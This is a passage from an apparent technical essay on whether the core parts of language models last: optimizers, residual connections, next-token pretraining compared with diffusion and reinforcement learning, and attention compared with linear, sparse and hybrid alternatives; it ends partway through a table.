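Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero, and the hats mark averages corrected for starting at zero. Suppose one weight's gradient is steadily 100 and another's is steadily 0.01. The fraction is close to 1 for both, so both weights move by about $\eta$. Developers don't have to choose a separate step size for each part of the network.

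Vaswani and colleagues used Adam to train the first transformer. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes AdamW, a variant that changes how training discourages large weights, as the unchallenged default for nearly a decade. But Gundlach and colleagues found that choosing Adam over plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) changed the computation needed by less than a factor of 2, and the difference didn't seem to grow with scale. They also cite work in which SGD came very close to Adam once researchers had found the right settings. Those settings are hard to find, so much of Adam's value lay in saving developers trouble. Gundlach and colleagues could hardly scale up a transformer with SGD when they used batches larger than 128.

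Adam lasted because for a long time no rival was good enough to justify giving up years of experience and thoroughly tested settings. A forecaster who discounted such conveniences would have expected it to disappear fairly soon.

Muon, introduced in 2024, was the first serious challenger. It treats a whole matrix of weights as a unit. If $M$ is the running average of the gradients for that matrix, the update is proportional to

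$$(MM^\top)^{-1/2}M,$$

which keeps the directions in $M$ but makes the steps along them equal. A direction in which $M$ is a hundred times stronger than in another gets no larger a step. *The Hitchhiker's Guide* puts the saving at about half the training steps for the same loss, and lists GLM-4.5, GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4 among the models whose developers adopted it. According to *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026), a version of Muon also trained Kimi K2, a model with a trillion parameters.

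Muon works on matrices, so developers who adopt it usually keep Adam or AdamW for the token vectors and various smaller sets of weights. This also made switching easier, because a team could try Muon on part of a model. *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026), which describes a family of Portuguese language models, reports that training was steadier with Muon in a pilot on about 25 billion tokens. The developers then used Muon for the attention and feedforward weights only.

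Muon can perform poorly when developers use it to fine-tune a model pretrained with Adam, apparently because the two optimizers favor different kinds of solution. A company with many Adam-trained models therefore can't simply switch to Muon for fine-tuning. *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (2026) indicates that the amount of pretraining data affects which optimizer fine-tunes better, and in November 2026 it still called AdamW the standard choice for pretraining language models. Subword tokens, which the 2017 transformer also used, may be another convenience that has lasted.

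### Essential features that survived

Gradient descent, backpropagation and residual connections have all lasted. Gradient descent changes the weights in the direction that lowers the loss, and backpropagation calculates that direction by working backward through the network. Erhan and colleagues relied on both in 2010, as did Jozefowicz and colleagues in 2016, and developers still do. Adam and Muon process gradients differently, but both need them.

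Backpropagation has been hard to displace because one backward pass computes how the loss responds to every weight in the network. The crudest alternative, changing one weight at a time and measuring the effect, would take about 8 billion runs to get the same information for a model with 8 billion weights. Cleverer alternatives exist, but they start at a very large disadvantage.

A residual connection adds a unit's input to its output, so the unit computes $x+F(x)$ instead of $F(x)$. The slope of this sum is

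$$\frac{d}{dx}\big(x+F(x)\big)=1+F'(x),$$

and the 1 gives the backward correction a path through the layer even if $F'(x)$ is close to zero. Vaswani and colleagues put such a connection around every attention and feedforward unit. Researchers have since tried to make transformers less reliant on them, but language models generally still have them in some form.

All three fit the dependence rule, since removing them greatly reduces capability and no known substitute restores enough of it. However, their names are also more general than those of the features that didn't last. "Gradient descent" covers plain gradient descent, Adam and Muon, so the term still applies after a switch from one to another, while "batch normalization" names one specific procedure.

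### Why these cases give no success rate

People remember these cases because they were surprising, so the ratio of features that lasted to features that didn't isn't a reliable measure of the rule's success rate. A paper that shows how to do without something everyone thought necessary can become famous, but nobody writes a paper to announce that this year's models still use backpropagation.

Suppose, as an invented example, that researchers judged 100 features essential and 90 of them lasted. If later writers describe 80% of the 10 failures and 10% of the 90 survivals, a reader will come across 8 failures and 9 survivals. The reader would then put the failure rate at $8/17$, or 47%, when the true rate is 10%.

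The rule says that essential features last longer than incidental ones, so a forecaster needs the failure rates of both. The rule would still be useful if half of all essential features disappeared within ten years, as long as nine-tenths of the incidental ones did too. The rate for incidental features is hard to estimate because most abandoned conveniences have been forgotten, and Adam is remembered partly because it lasted. The cases also aren't independent. ReLUs, better starting weights, normalization and residual connections all made deep networks easier to train, so changes that affected one often affected the others. Counting each as a separate test would overstate the evidence.

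A better method is to list all the parts of one system and follow each of them. The 2017 transformer can serve as a small example if we compare it with the design that Gundlach and colleagues treat as standard for a modern language model, and include developments in optimizers.

| Part of the 2017 transformer | Usual choice in language models now |
|---|---|
| Attention | Kept, though some models use full attention in only some layers |
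| Residual connections | Kept |
| Subword tokens | Kept |
| Separate networks for reading the input and writing the output | One network for both |
| ReLU in the feedforward units | SwiGLU, a smoother function with an added gate |
| Layer normalization after each unit | A simpler normalization before each unit |
| Sine-wave position patterns | Rotary position encodings |
| Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training | Often none, because models rarely see enough repetition to memorize their data |
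| Adam | AdamW, sometimes combined with Muon |

This list supports the rule better than the famous cases do. Gundlach and colleagues measured how much computation several of the replacements saved. New activation functions and position encodings saved a little, and changes to normalization saved somewhat more, though still less than a factor of 2. Developers replaced these implementations easily and often, while they kept attention in at least part of the network. In 2017, Vaswani and colleagues tried learned position patterns in place of their sine waves and got nearly identical results, which suggested that the model did not depend on that choice even before developers switched to a different position encoding.

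But the 2017 transformer is a selected case, included only because later systems based on it succeeded. A forecaster in 2016 would have been following recurrent networks, and a similar table for those would show that their central feature had disappeared. A fair test would pick the leading systems at some past date without regard to what came later, record how much each part contributed according to experiments available then, and count how many parts remained after a fixed number of years.

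## Next-token pretraining

Next-token pretraining combines a large body of human text, the objective of predicting that text, and a left-to-right order of prediction. Developers could change any one of these and keep the other two, so betting that pretraining will last means making three separate bets. Alignment methods that look for human-like concepts inside a model may depend only on training with human text.

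### Why it trains efficiently

Next-token pretraining minimizes the average of $-\log p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$ over the tokens $x_1, x_2, \dots$ of a text. Multiplying these probabilities together gives the model's probability for the whole text, so a model that predicts one token at a time can in principle represent any distribution over texts. Training is also fast because a transformer processes all the positions in a text at once, so a 4,000-token document yields about 4,000 scored predictions in a single pass.

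Each prediction also teaches the model a lot. A choice among 100,000 tokens carries up to $\log_2 100{,}000 \approx 16.6$ bits of information, so a 10,000-token text carries up to 166,000 bits. If a model instead writes a 10,000-token attempt at a problem and learns only whether the attempt passed, it gets at most one bit.

Both figures are upper limits. Much of language is predictable, so the average token carries less information. The largest GPT-2 had a loss of 2.4 nats on a broad collection of text, or about 3.5 bits per token. A pass-or-fail reward carries a full bit only if the model succeeds half the time. If it succeeds on 1% of attempts, the average is 0.08 bits, and if it never succeeds, the reward carries no information. The reward's bits can be more valuable, since they concern exactly what the developer wants, while many of the bits in a web page concern details such as somebody's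 surname. But prediction provides so many more bits that it makes sense to start there and turn to reinforcement learning once the model sometimes succeeds.

### Changing the order

Diffusion language models learn from the same kind of text without reading it from left to right. Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Diffusion Models*, trained one called LLaDA with 8 billion parameters. For each training text they drew a random number $t$ between 0 and 1, hid each token with probability $t$, and trained the network to fill the gaps using the visible tokens on both sides. The loss is

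$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{mask}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i\ \text{hidden}}\log p(x_i \mid \text{visible tokens})\Big],$$

where the factor $1/t$ makes up for the smaller number of gaps when $t$ is small. To write an answer, LLaDA starts with every token hidden and predicts them all at once. It keeps the predictions it is most confident about, hides the rest again and repeats.

LLaDA was trained on 2.3 trillion tokens, and Meta's Llama 3 8B on 15 trillion. LLaDA scored higher on tests of general knowledge (65.9 against 65.4) and grade-school mathematics (70.7 against 53.1), but lower on a common-sense test (72.5 against 79.1) and short programming tasks (38.2 against 47.4). The training texts differed, so these scores can't isolate the effect of prediction order, but they show that a model can acquire broad abilities without predicting from left to right. The researchers conclude that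 these abilities come from modeling the distribution of language, regardless of the order of prediction.

Order affects what a model can recall. Given a line from a famous Chinese poem, OpenAI's GPT-4o produced the next line 82.7% of the time but the preceding line only 34.3% of the time. LLaDA's rates were 48.8% and 42.4%, respectively.

A larger training run brought diffusion models closer to ordinary ones. *Improved Large Language Diffusion Models* (Nie, Min and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor trained on 12 trillion tokens. Before any fine-tuning, it averaged 63.9 on eight tests, compared with 63.3 for Qwen2.5 7B, a left-to-right model from Alibaba. After fine-tuning on instructions, it averaged 67.1 and Qwen averaged 77.1. The researchers attribute much of that gap to reinforcement learning, which only Qwen had received, but they did not test this.

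*Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) gives the best measurement of how much training computation a model saves by predicting tokens in order. An earlier study had estimated that diffusion models need about 16 times as much computation as autoregressive models to reach the same loss. Wang and colleagues trained about 1,700 models and put the figure at 12.8, after replacing the usual upper bound on a diffusion model's loss with an exact calculation. They also trained models that write short blocks from left to right and use diffusion only inside each block. Combined with an architecture that needs less computation, blocks of 32 tokens cut the multiple to 7.8, blocks of 8 to 4.6, and blocks of 4 to 3.0.

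A block of one token would be ordinary next-token prediction, so diffusion reduces its compute largely by restoring the left-to-right order. The gap may also narrow with scale. If the fitted curves continued to hold, the multiple of 12.8 at $10^{20}$ operations would fall to about 7 at $10^{24}$, but that is an extrapolation by a factor of 10,000.

These comparisons assume that computation is scarce and text is plentiful. Nie and colleagues (2026) cite studies in which diffusion models overtook left-to-right models when both had to train many times on a limited amount of text. The diffusion models probably benefited because each pass hides different tokens, which gives them new predictions to learn from. If developers run short of good text, the left-to-right order could lose its advantage.

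### Converting a finished model

Developers can also pretrain from left to right and change the order afterwards. Google DeepMind made DiffusionGemma this way from Gemma 4, an open-weight model with 25.2 billion parameters. According to the *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (2026), the conversion used less than 10% as many tokens as Gemma 4's training. DiffusionGemma starts with a block of 256 random tokens and revises the whole block about 12 times on average. It then adds the block to the text and begins another, so it still writes the blocks from left to right. It can also write one token at a time with the same weights.

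| Test | Gemma 4 | DiffusionGemma, left to right | DiffusionGemma, diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026 (competition mathematics) | 88.3 | 84.2 | 69.1 |
| GPQA Diamond (difficult science questions) | 82.3 | 79.8 | 73.2 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 (programming) | 77.1 | 71.4 | 69.1 |
| Tau2 Retail (customer-service agent) | 85.5 | 75.4 | 71.5 |
| Tokens per second for one user | 303 | 204 | 1,479 |

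Diffusion makes the model about five times as fast for a single user, but ordinary Gemma 4 processes more text in total once a chip serves around 32 requests together. In its *DiffusionGemma* announcement, Google recommends ordinary Gemma 4 where quality matters most. Some of the lost quality may come from the conversion, which optimized for speed and made answers shorter. Mercury 2, a commercial diffusion model, scored 91.7 on the same AIME test, so diffusion can evidently support strong mathematical reasoning. Its size is not public, so it is hard to say how much computation that score required.

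DiffusionGemma is weak evidence that developers could do without next-token pretraining, because its abilities came from a model pretrained that way. The technical report describes starting from such a model as common practice, since pretraining from scratch would be too expensive.

### Predicting further ahead

A more widespread change keeps the next-token objective and adds to it. In multi-token prediction, the model has $K$ extra outputs that predict tokens further ahead. After "The cat sat", the main output should predict "on", while two extra outputs should predict "the" and "mat". Training minimizes

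$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{next}} + \frac{\lambda}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathcal{L}_k,$$

where $\mathcal{L}_k$ is the loss of the $k$-th extra output and $\lambda$ sets how much the extra outputs count. Teoh (2026), in *Multi-Token Prediction Done Right*, lists DeepSeek-V3 and its successor, Nemotron 3, GLM-5 and Kimi K3 among the models that use it. It tends to improve mathematics and programming, perhaps because a model that looks only one token ahead has little reason to plan. It also speeds up writing, because the extra outputs can draft several tokens for the main output to check in one pass.

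Teoh's analysis suggests that the next-token prediction remains the part that matters most. Let $p$ be an extra output's probabilities for some future token, $q$ the model's own next-token probabilities when it reaches that point, and $x$ the token that actually occurs, written as a 1 in that token's place and 0 elsewhere. Training changes the extra output in proportion to

$$p - x = (p - q) + (q - x).$$

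The term $p-q$ pulls the extra output toward the model's later, better-informed prediction. The term $q-x$ is mostly noise from whichever token occurred. When Teoh removed this noisy term, next-token prediction improved at every size tested, from 167 million to 1.2 billion parameters. The extra outputs were most useful when they were trained to match the main one.

*Efficient Pre-Training with Token Superposition* (2026) describes another variation. The model first reads averages of several neighboring tokens and predicts the next group, which lets it get through more text. It then switches to ordinary next-token training.

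### What reinforcement learning adds

Reinforcement learning is the most likely replacement for human text, because a model can practice on problems whose answers a program can check. How much human text it could replace depends on whether it creates new abilities or mainly draws out ones the model learned in pretraining.

Researchers usually test this by giving models many attempts at each problem. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in $k$ attempts is $1-(1-p)^k$. Suppose a pretrained model solves each of ten problems 5% of the time, and after reinforcement learning it solves six of them 90% of the time and the other four never. With one attempt per problem, it solves 5% of the problems on average before reinforcement learning and 54% after. With a hundred attempts per problem, it solves 99% before and 60% after.

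Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in several families of models. The models trained with reinforcement learning solved more problems when given few attempts, but the pretrained models overtook them when both had many. On one set of problems, a pretrained model with 32 billion parameters led by about 9 points at 128 attempts. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the result. Yue and colleagues read the pretrained model's reasoning on 25 problems it rarely solved, and found at least one correct chain of reasoning on 24 of them. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) describes a similar test on 29 grade-school problems that a model got right only after reinforcement learning. The model from before that training solved all 29 within 64 attempts.

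A model trained with reinforcement learning can choose mostly the same tokens as the original model. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied a 4-billion-parameter model whose accuracy on 120 competition problems rose from 10.0% to 19.3% with reinforcement learning. They let the original model write, but used the trained model's token wherever the two models' top choices differed. Replacing about 4% of the tokens this way recovered 90.5% of the gain. Making the original model begin with the word "Alright" recovered 35%. However, each replaced token can change everything that follows, and the answers became almost twice as long. So the 4% includes many of the decisions about how to approach a problem, which may be the hardest part.

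Those who think reinforcement learning can create abilities reply that Yue and colleagues tested a limited form of it. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) explains that in standard training, a model learns nothing from a problem it never solves. Yue and colleagues' result may therefore show only that developers need to introduce hard problems gradually.

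In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) trained a model on puzzles in a programming language they had invented, so it could not have seen solutions during pretraining. The model solved none of the test puzzles in 128 attempts, and training with a pass-or-fail reward failed. They then gave partial credit for each test case a program passed, and later returned to the pass-or-fail reward. For about 450 steps the model still succeeded less than 1% of the time. Then its success rate rose abruptly, and it eventually solved every test puzzle. Reinforcement learning can therefore do more than choose among solutions a model already finds occasionally. The skills carried over to harder versions of familiar tasks, but poorly to tasks that needed a different kind of solution.

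The evidence from agents is weaker. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao et al., 2026) tested agents on questions that require one search to find out what to search for next. With 64 attempts at each question, reinforcement learning raised the number solved from 77 to 81 out of 100. The trained agent solved five questions that the original had failed and failed one that the original had solved. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 22% of the time. On mathematics problems without tools, the model solved 84 both before and after training.

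The two sides may be describing the same process. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning builds complex skills by making simpler ones reliable. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a problem takes 20 steps and the pretrained model gets each right 60% of the time. It will solve the whole problem about once in 27,000 attempts, too rarely to show up in any practical test. If training raises the success rate on each step to 95%, the model will solve the whole problem 36% of the time. It can then do something it effectively couldn't do before, without having learned any new step.

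Either way, how much reinforcement learning helps seems to depend on what the model has already learned. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning helped most when pretraining had included a small amount of difficult material. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* describes a case in which the same recipe greatly improved Qwen's reasoning but failed on Llama, apparently because only Qwen had trained on enough worked reasoning to be able to check and correct itself beforehand.

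A model can need surprisingly little pretraining, at least for easy tasks. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), reinforcement learning on grade-school mathematics began to work after a 1-billion-parameter model had trained on only 4 billion tokens, although some runs failed. By 10 billion tokens, reinforcement learning alone did about as well as the standard sequence of training on example answers and then applying reinforcement learning. The result may not hold for research-level work, but it leaves open how much text developers will need once they get better at reinforcement learning.

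### The case that pretraining is ending

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told a machine-learning conference in December 2024 that "pre-training as we know it will unquestionably end". He argued that computation keeps growing while the supply of text does not, because there is only one internet. He suggested agents, synthetic data and longer reasoning as possible successors.

The balance has shifted in the direction he described. According to *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs*, an essay on models that might reason without text, AI companies until recently used about 100 times as much computation for pretraining as for later training, but xAI's announcement of Grok 4 in 2025 seemed to imply roughly equal amounts. One company's announcement is weak evidence about the whole industry, and a larger share for later training doesn't mean that pretraining has shrunk. Companies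 that publish their methods still pretrain their models, as the use of multi-token prediction in GLM-5 and Kimi K3 shows. Pretraining is also still useful, since OpenAI researchers found in 2026 that better next-token prediction improves the reasoning a model does without writing it down.

Synthetic data makes "human text" harder to define. Yue and colleagues found that a model that learns from another model's answers can gain abilities that reinforcement learning alone would not have given it. But the models that write synthetic text learned from human text and write in human languages, so their output can pass on human concepts. It is less certain whether those concepts stay intact after many generations of models.

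Sutton and David Silver, another leading researcher in reinforcement learning, proposed a more radical change in their 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. They expect AI systems to run out of useful human data to imitate, and want agents to learn mostly from the consequences of their own actions. One of their examples is AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that started with about 100,000 human proofs and generated a hundred million more by working with a program that checks proofs. The checker can supply a reliable reward almost indefinitely, but few fields outside mathematics have a comparable source of reward.

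*Agent Learning via Early Experience* (2025) gives Silver and Sutton's view some support. Language-model agents that had first learned from the results of their own actions did better after reinforcement learning than agents that had only imitated experts. But both groups were pretrained language models. The most advanced general systems of 2026 whose methods are public also add experience to pretraining, and none is evidence that experience can replace it. They may still be right about later systems, especially as agents collect more experience of ordinary work.

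LeCun objects to predicting tokens at all. He has argued that if each token has an independent chance $e$ of taking an answer off course, the chance that an answer of $n$ tokens stays correct is $(1-e)^n$. With $e=0.001$ and $n=10{,}000$, that is less than 1 in 20,000. The calculation is correct, but its assumptions don't hold for current models, which can notice and fix mistakes. The trained model in Zhang and colleagues' experiment wrote "Wait" an average of 5.7 times per answer, compared with 0.3 for the original model. DiffusionGemma can change any token in its current block, which should help if irreversible mistakes are the main problem, but it still did worse than Gemma 4.

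LeCun also argues that predicting abstract states keeps a model from wasting effort on unpredictable details. This is more convincing for video than for text. A video model could use most of its capacity to predict the exact movement of leaves, whereas people have already filtered text down to what they thought worth writing. If the most capable systems come to learn mainly from video and physical interaction, human text could lose its central place in training even though models would still learn by prediction.

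### What alignment work can rely on

The left-to-right order is the easiest of the three parts to replace. Developers have good reason to keep it during pretraining, where giving it up can multiply the cost by 3 to 13. But they can cheaply convert a finished model into a diffusion model, and they already have a reason to do so for uses where speed matters. A safety method that assumes a model never revises a token after writing it could stop working after such a conversion. Whether people can follow what a diffusion model computes between revisions is a separate question.

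Capability seems to depend on training models to predict missing text, since LLaDA, DiffusionGemma and the models with multi-token prediction all keep this objective in some form. Predicting exactly one token at a time is less likely to last.

General-purpose systems also seem to depend on human text at present, and they probably get their human-like concepts from it. A model needs those concepts to predict what people write, whether it continues a page or fills gaps in one. Probes for deception could therefore plausibly work on diffusion models too, although researchers would have to check. Zhang and colleagues' result is also encouraging for anyone who relies on these concepts, because the original model could still write about 96% of the tokens in a successful answer.

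However, competition gives developers a reason to keep human text only where it adds capability. A developer might find that mathematics, code and synthetic instructions supply nearly all the useful skills, and cut down on the fiction, letters and arguments from which models learn about people. Researchers could test how likely this is by training otherwise similar models with and without such writing, then comparing their performance and how well probes for deception work on them. In Sun and colleagues' puzzles, the model also learned a skill for which no human example existed, and concepts from human text may be a poor guide to how a model uses such skills.

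## Attention

To predict the next token, a model has to find the parts of the earlier text that the prediction depends on. In a transformer, attention does this by comparing the current position with every earlier one. Nearly all leading language models since 2017 have used attention in some form, but on long texts it takes more computation than any other operation, so developers have a strong reason to replace it.

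### How the lookup works

At each position, a layer multiplies the position's vector by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. The query represents the information needed at this position, the key labels what the position contains, and the value is what other positions receive from it. With the queries, keys and values of all positions stacked as the rows of $Q$, $K$ and $V$, the output is

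$$\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt d}\right)V,$$

where $d$ is the length of a key. The product $QK^\top$ holds a score for every pair of positions. Dividing by $\sqrt d$ stops the scores from growing just because the vectors are longer. The softmax exponentiates each score and divides by the sum, so that each position's weights add up to 1. In a language model, a position can use only itself and earlier positions.

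This example uses the text "Ana owes 7, Ben owes 4, Cem owes 9, and Ana owes", with invented vectors of length 4. The query at the last word is (2, 2, 0, 0). An earlier layer has recorded whose debt each number is, so the keys at the three numbers are (2, 2, 0, 0), (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 2, 2). The dot products are 8, 2 and 0, and dividing by $\sqrt4$ gives scores of 4, 1 and 0. Ignoring the other words, the softmax turns these scores into weights of 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017. If the values are 7, 4 and 9, the output is 6.89. Doubling the query's length raises the first weight to 0.997 and the output to 6.99, so attention can come arbitrarily close to selecting a single item.

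A text of $N$ tokens requires $N(N+1)/2$ comparisons, which is about half a million for 1,000 tokens and 50 million for 10,000. The model also stores every key and value in a key-value cache so that it doesn't have to recompute them for each new token. The cache grows in proportion to the length of the text. In a configuration that *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes as common, each layer stores 8 keys and 8 values per token. Each key or value consists of 128 two-byte numbers, so a layer needs 4,096 bytes per token. A model with 60 such layers would need 246 gigabytes for a text of a million tokens.

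Dubach, in *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand*, cites a proof by Duman Keles and colleagues that the amount of computation attention requires is inherent in the mechanism, not just a result of poor engineering. The proof assumes a standard conjecture about computation. If the conjecture holds, a layer that needs much less computation must compute something other than attention.

Attention does two things that a substitute would also have to do. It gives a model exact recall of anything earlier in the text, and it lets developers train the model on all positions in parallel, which is largely why it replaced recurrent networks in 2017.

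### Substitutes with a fixed memory

Linear attention leaves out the softmax. The output at position $t$ is then a plain weighted sum, and its terms can be regrouped:

$$\sum_{s\le t}(q_t\cdot k_s)\,v_s=\Big(\sum_{s\le t}v_sk_s^\top\Big)q_t = S_t\,q_t.$$

The matrix $S_t$ stays the same size however long the text is. For each new token, the model adds $v_tk_t^\top$ to the matrix and can then discard the token's key and value. According to codepointer's *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, the linear layers in Moonshot's Kimi K3 keep one 128 × 128 matrix per head (a head is one of several lookups that a layer runs in parallel). Each matrix holds as many numbers as the keys and values of 64 tokens.

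Values stored in the same state can interfere with each other. Suppose keys have only two entries, and Ana's key is (1, 0) and Ben's is (0, 1). After we store 7 for Ana and 4 for Ben, the state is (7, 4), and looking up either name gives the right answer. A third key, Cem's, has to overlap with the others, say (0.6, 0.8). Adding his 9 changes the state to (12.4, 11.2), so looking up Ana now gives 12.4 instead of 7.

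Gated DeltaNet reduces this damage by writing only what the state gets wrong. Its update is

$$S_t=\gamma_tS_{t-1}+\beta_t\,(v_t-\gamma_tS_{t-1}k_t)\,k_t^\top,$$

where $\gamma_t$ sets how much of the old state to keep and $\beta_t$ how strongly to write. In the example, with both equal to 1, the state (7, 4) already returns 7.4 for Cem, so the update adds only the missing 1.6 in the direction of his key. The new state is (7.96, 5.28). Cem's debt is now exactly right and Ana's is off by about 1 instead of 5.4. Longer keys leave more room, but a state of any fixed size eventually fills up.

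State-space models such as Mamba have a similar design, derived from the mathematics of dynamical systems. They too carry a fixed-size state forward, and Mamba uses the current token to set how much to write to that state and how much to forget. *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) gives the state update for Lightning Attention, a kind of linear attention, as $S_t=\gamma S_{t-1}+v_tk_t^\top$, and gives the same update for Mamba-2 except that $\gamma$ varies from token to token.

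All these designs train in parallel because their updates, unlike an LSTM's, are linear in the state, so a chip can combine many of them at once. They are therefore a good substitute for attention in one of its two functions, parallel training. Whether they can also match its recall is an open question.

### Looking up fewer positions

Sparse attention keeps the individual keys and values but uses only some of them. In the simplest version, a sliding window, each position attends only to the most recent tokens. Other versions choose positions by content. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (Lai, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes one that the Chinese company MiniMax uses in its M3 model. A small index first scores all earlier tokens, using little compute, and picks 16 blocks of 128 tokens. Ordinary attention then runs only on the tokens in those blocks, at most 2,048.

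Reading only 2,048 positions of a million-token text would reduce attention computation about 250-fold on average if selecting them took no computation. The measured reduction is 28.4-fold, because the index that selects them still has to scan the whole text. A model with 109 billion parameters, trained from scratch with this design on 3 trillion tokens, performed about as well as one with full attention. The design can still fail if the index misses the passage that matters, but the passage remains stored, and the index may select it for a later token.

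### What fixed memories lose

Designs without attention did poorly on early tests of recall. *Zoology* (2023) compared 17 language models, some with attention and others built on gated convolutions, which mix positions through learned filters. The attention models' advantage was largest at recalling an association from earlier in the text, like the debts above. On this task, an attention model with 70 million parameters beat a gated-convolution model with 1.4 billion. Adding a little attention, applied only where the input required it, closed 97.4% of the gap. In the inequality for replacing a feature, $L$ was large but $R$ was about 0.97.

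Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024), in *Repeat After Me*, proved that a two-layer transformer can copy extremely long strings, while any model with a fixed-size state can copy only a limited amount, because a state of $b$ bits can distinguish at most $2^b$ texts. With a vocabulary of 100,000, each random token takes 16.6 bits, so a state stored as a 128 × 128 matrix at 16 bits per number can hold at most about 15,800 random tokens.

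That ceiling is higher than it sounds, because a large model has dozens of layers with dozens of heads each. A thousand such matrices could in principle hold nearly 16 million random tokens, and most documents are far more compressible than random tokens, so the proof doesn't rule out copying a long document. Experiments are more telling than the proof. Jelassi and colleagues tested pretrained models and found that transformers were far better at copying and retrieving text. Those models predate Gated DeltaNet, so the size of the gap is out of date, although the counting argument still applies.

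Researchers soon found that a few attention layers gave much of the benefit. *Jamba* (2024) reports that models with 1.3 billion parameters did better with a mixture of attention and Mamba than with either alone, and that one attention layer for every seven Mamba layers worked as well as one for every three. *An Empirical Study of Mamba-based Language Models* (2024) describes an 8-billion-parameter hybrid in which only 4 of 56 layers, or 7%, use attention. That figure counts feedforward units as separate layers. Without them, the share is 4 of 28, or 14%, so published shares are comparable only if they count layers the same way.

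Standard benchmarks poorly measure how much attention a model needs. In *A Systematic Analysis of Hybrid Linear Attention* (2025), models with 340 million parameters averaged around 44% on six short question-answering tests whatever their type of linear attention, and the best version of Gated DeltaNet had no full attention. These tests rarely require a model to find something thousands of tokens back.

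### MiniMax changes course twice

MiniMax's MiniMax-Text-01 mixed Lightning Attention with full attention and seemed to match pure full attention on the standard tests of the time. At larger scale, the hybrid was clearly worse at reasoning that combines several pieces of information. For its next main model, M2, the company went back to full attention in all 62 layers.

MiniMax (2025) explained the decision that October. It suggested that the only reason to use efficient attention is to save money, since hardly anyone would bother with it if computation were unlimited. The saving was uncertain because software for linear attention was immature. Linear layers were sensitive to low-precision arithmetic and did not yet work smoothly with the methods companies use to reuse earlier computation and draft several tokens at once. The main obstacle was evaluation, because the company could build a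 test for each weakness it discovered but could not know which ones it had missed.

*The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) gives results for a version of M2 that used sliding windows in some layers.

| Test | Full attention | With sliding windows |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 85.5 | 85.6 |
| Mathematics (MATH) | 60.3 | 60.3 |
| Finding common words in 32,000 tokens | 99.0 | 99.0 |
| Finding common words in 128,000 tokens | 90.0 | 72.0 |
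| Translating into English from reference material in the prompt | 60.0 | 45.0 |

Judging by the first three rows alone, full attention would seem incidental. After fine-tuning, the hybrid was also worse at some agent tasks, including a telecom customer-service test where the score fell from 32.5 to 21.0, though it was better at a few others.

These results come from a converted model. MiniMax pretrained with full attention, then introduced the windows and trained for hundreds of billions to trillions more tokens. By the time the windows were introduced, the network had already formed heads that retrieve distant information, and further training could hardly change them. The performance losses show what this network relied on, and a hybrid trained from the start might have lost less. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes sliding-window hybrids that matched or beat full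 attention once each head could learn to give almost no weight to every token. MiniMax had said that its own problem was unrelated to this.

Many readers took MiniMax's explanation to mean that efficient attention was finished. In *Trouble in LA LA Land*, tscholak (2025), whose team was building hybrids, objected that MiniMax had not said this. The company had written that the benefits of efficient attention would grow as texts got longer. By June 2026 it had released M3, which uses full attention in 3 of its 60 layers and sparse attention in the other 57.

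### Kimi and DeepSeek

In the same month that MiniMax defended full attention, Moonshot published *Kimi Linear*. It reports that a hybrid with about three linear attention layers for every full attention layer outperformed full attention on short texts, long texts and reinforcement learning. The linear layers use Kimi Delta Attention (KDA), a version of Gated DeltaNet with finer control over what the state discards.

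Kimi K3 uses nearly the same design at almost 60 times the size, with 2.8 trillion parameters, 69 KDA layers and 24 full-attention layers. It was very close to the frontier at its release. Only Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored higher on AA-Briefcase, a test of office work by agents, according to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026). The company's K3.1 Pro, which followed in November, replaces the 24 full-attention layers with sparse ones that read at most 2,048 positions per query, according to Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*.

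DeepSeek-V4 compresses the stored text in two ways and uses no linear attention. According to Lockwood's *DeepSeek V4 Pro*, some layers merge every 4 tokens into one entry and read the 1,024 most relevant entries. Others merge every 128 tokens into one entry and read all the entries. For a million tokens, the first kind of layer chooses from 250,000 entries and the second reads about 7,800. Both also read the most recent tokens uncompressed. At this length, the larger V4 needs 27% of the computation per token and 10% of the cache that DeepSeek's previous model needed. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a 40-layer successor in which the first two layers use only a sliding window and the other 38 use compressed sparse attention.

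*The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (Tan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) classifies 58 documented releases. The number that mixed different kinds of attention or memory rose from none of the 6 in 2022 and 2023 to 9 of 25 (36%) in 2024 and 2025, and 17 of 27 (63%) in 2026, up to late September. The next table combines this inventory with figures from Raschka and MiniMax, and counts a layer as full only if it weighs every earlier token.

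| Model | Release | Full-attention layers | Other layers |
|---|---|---|---|
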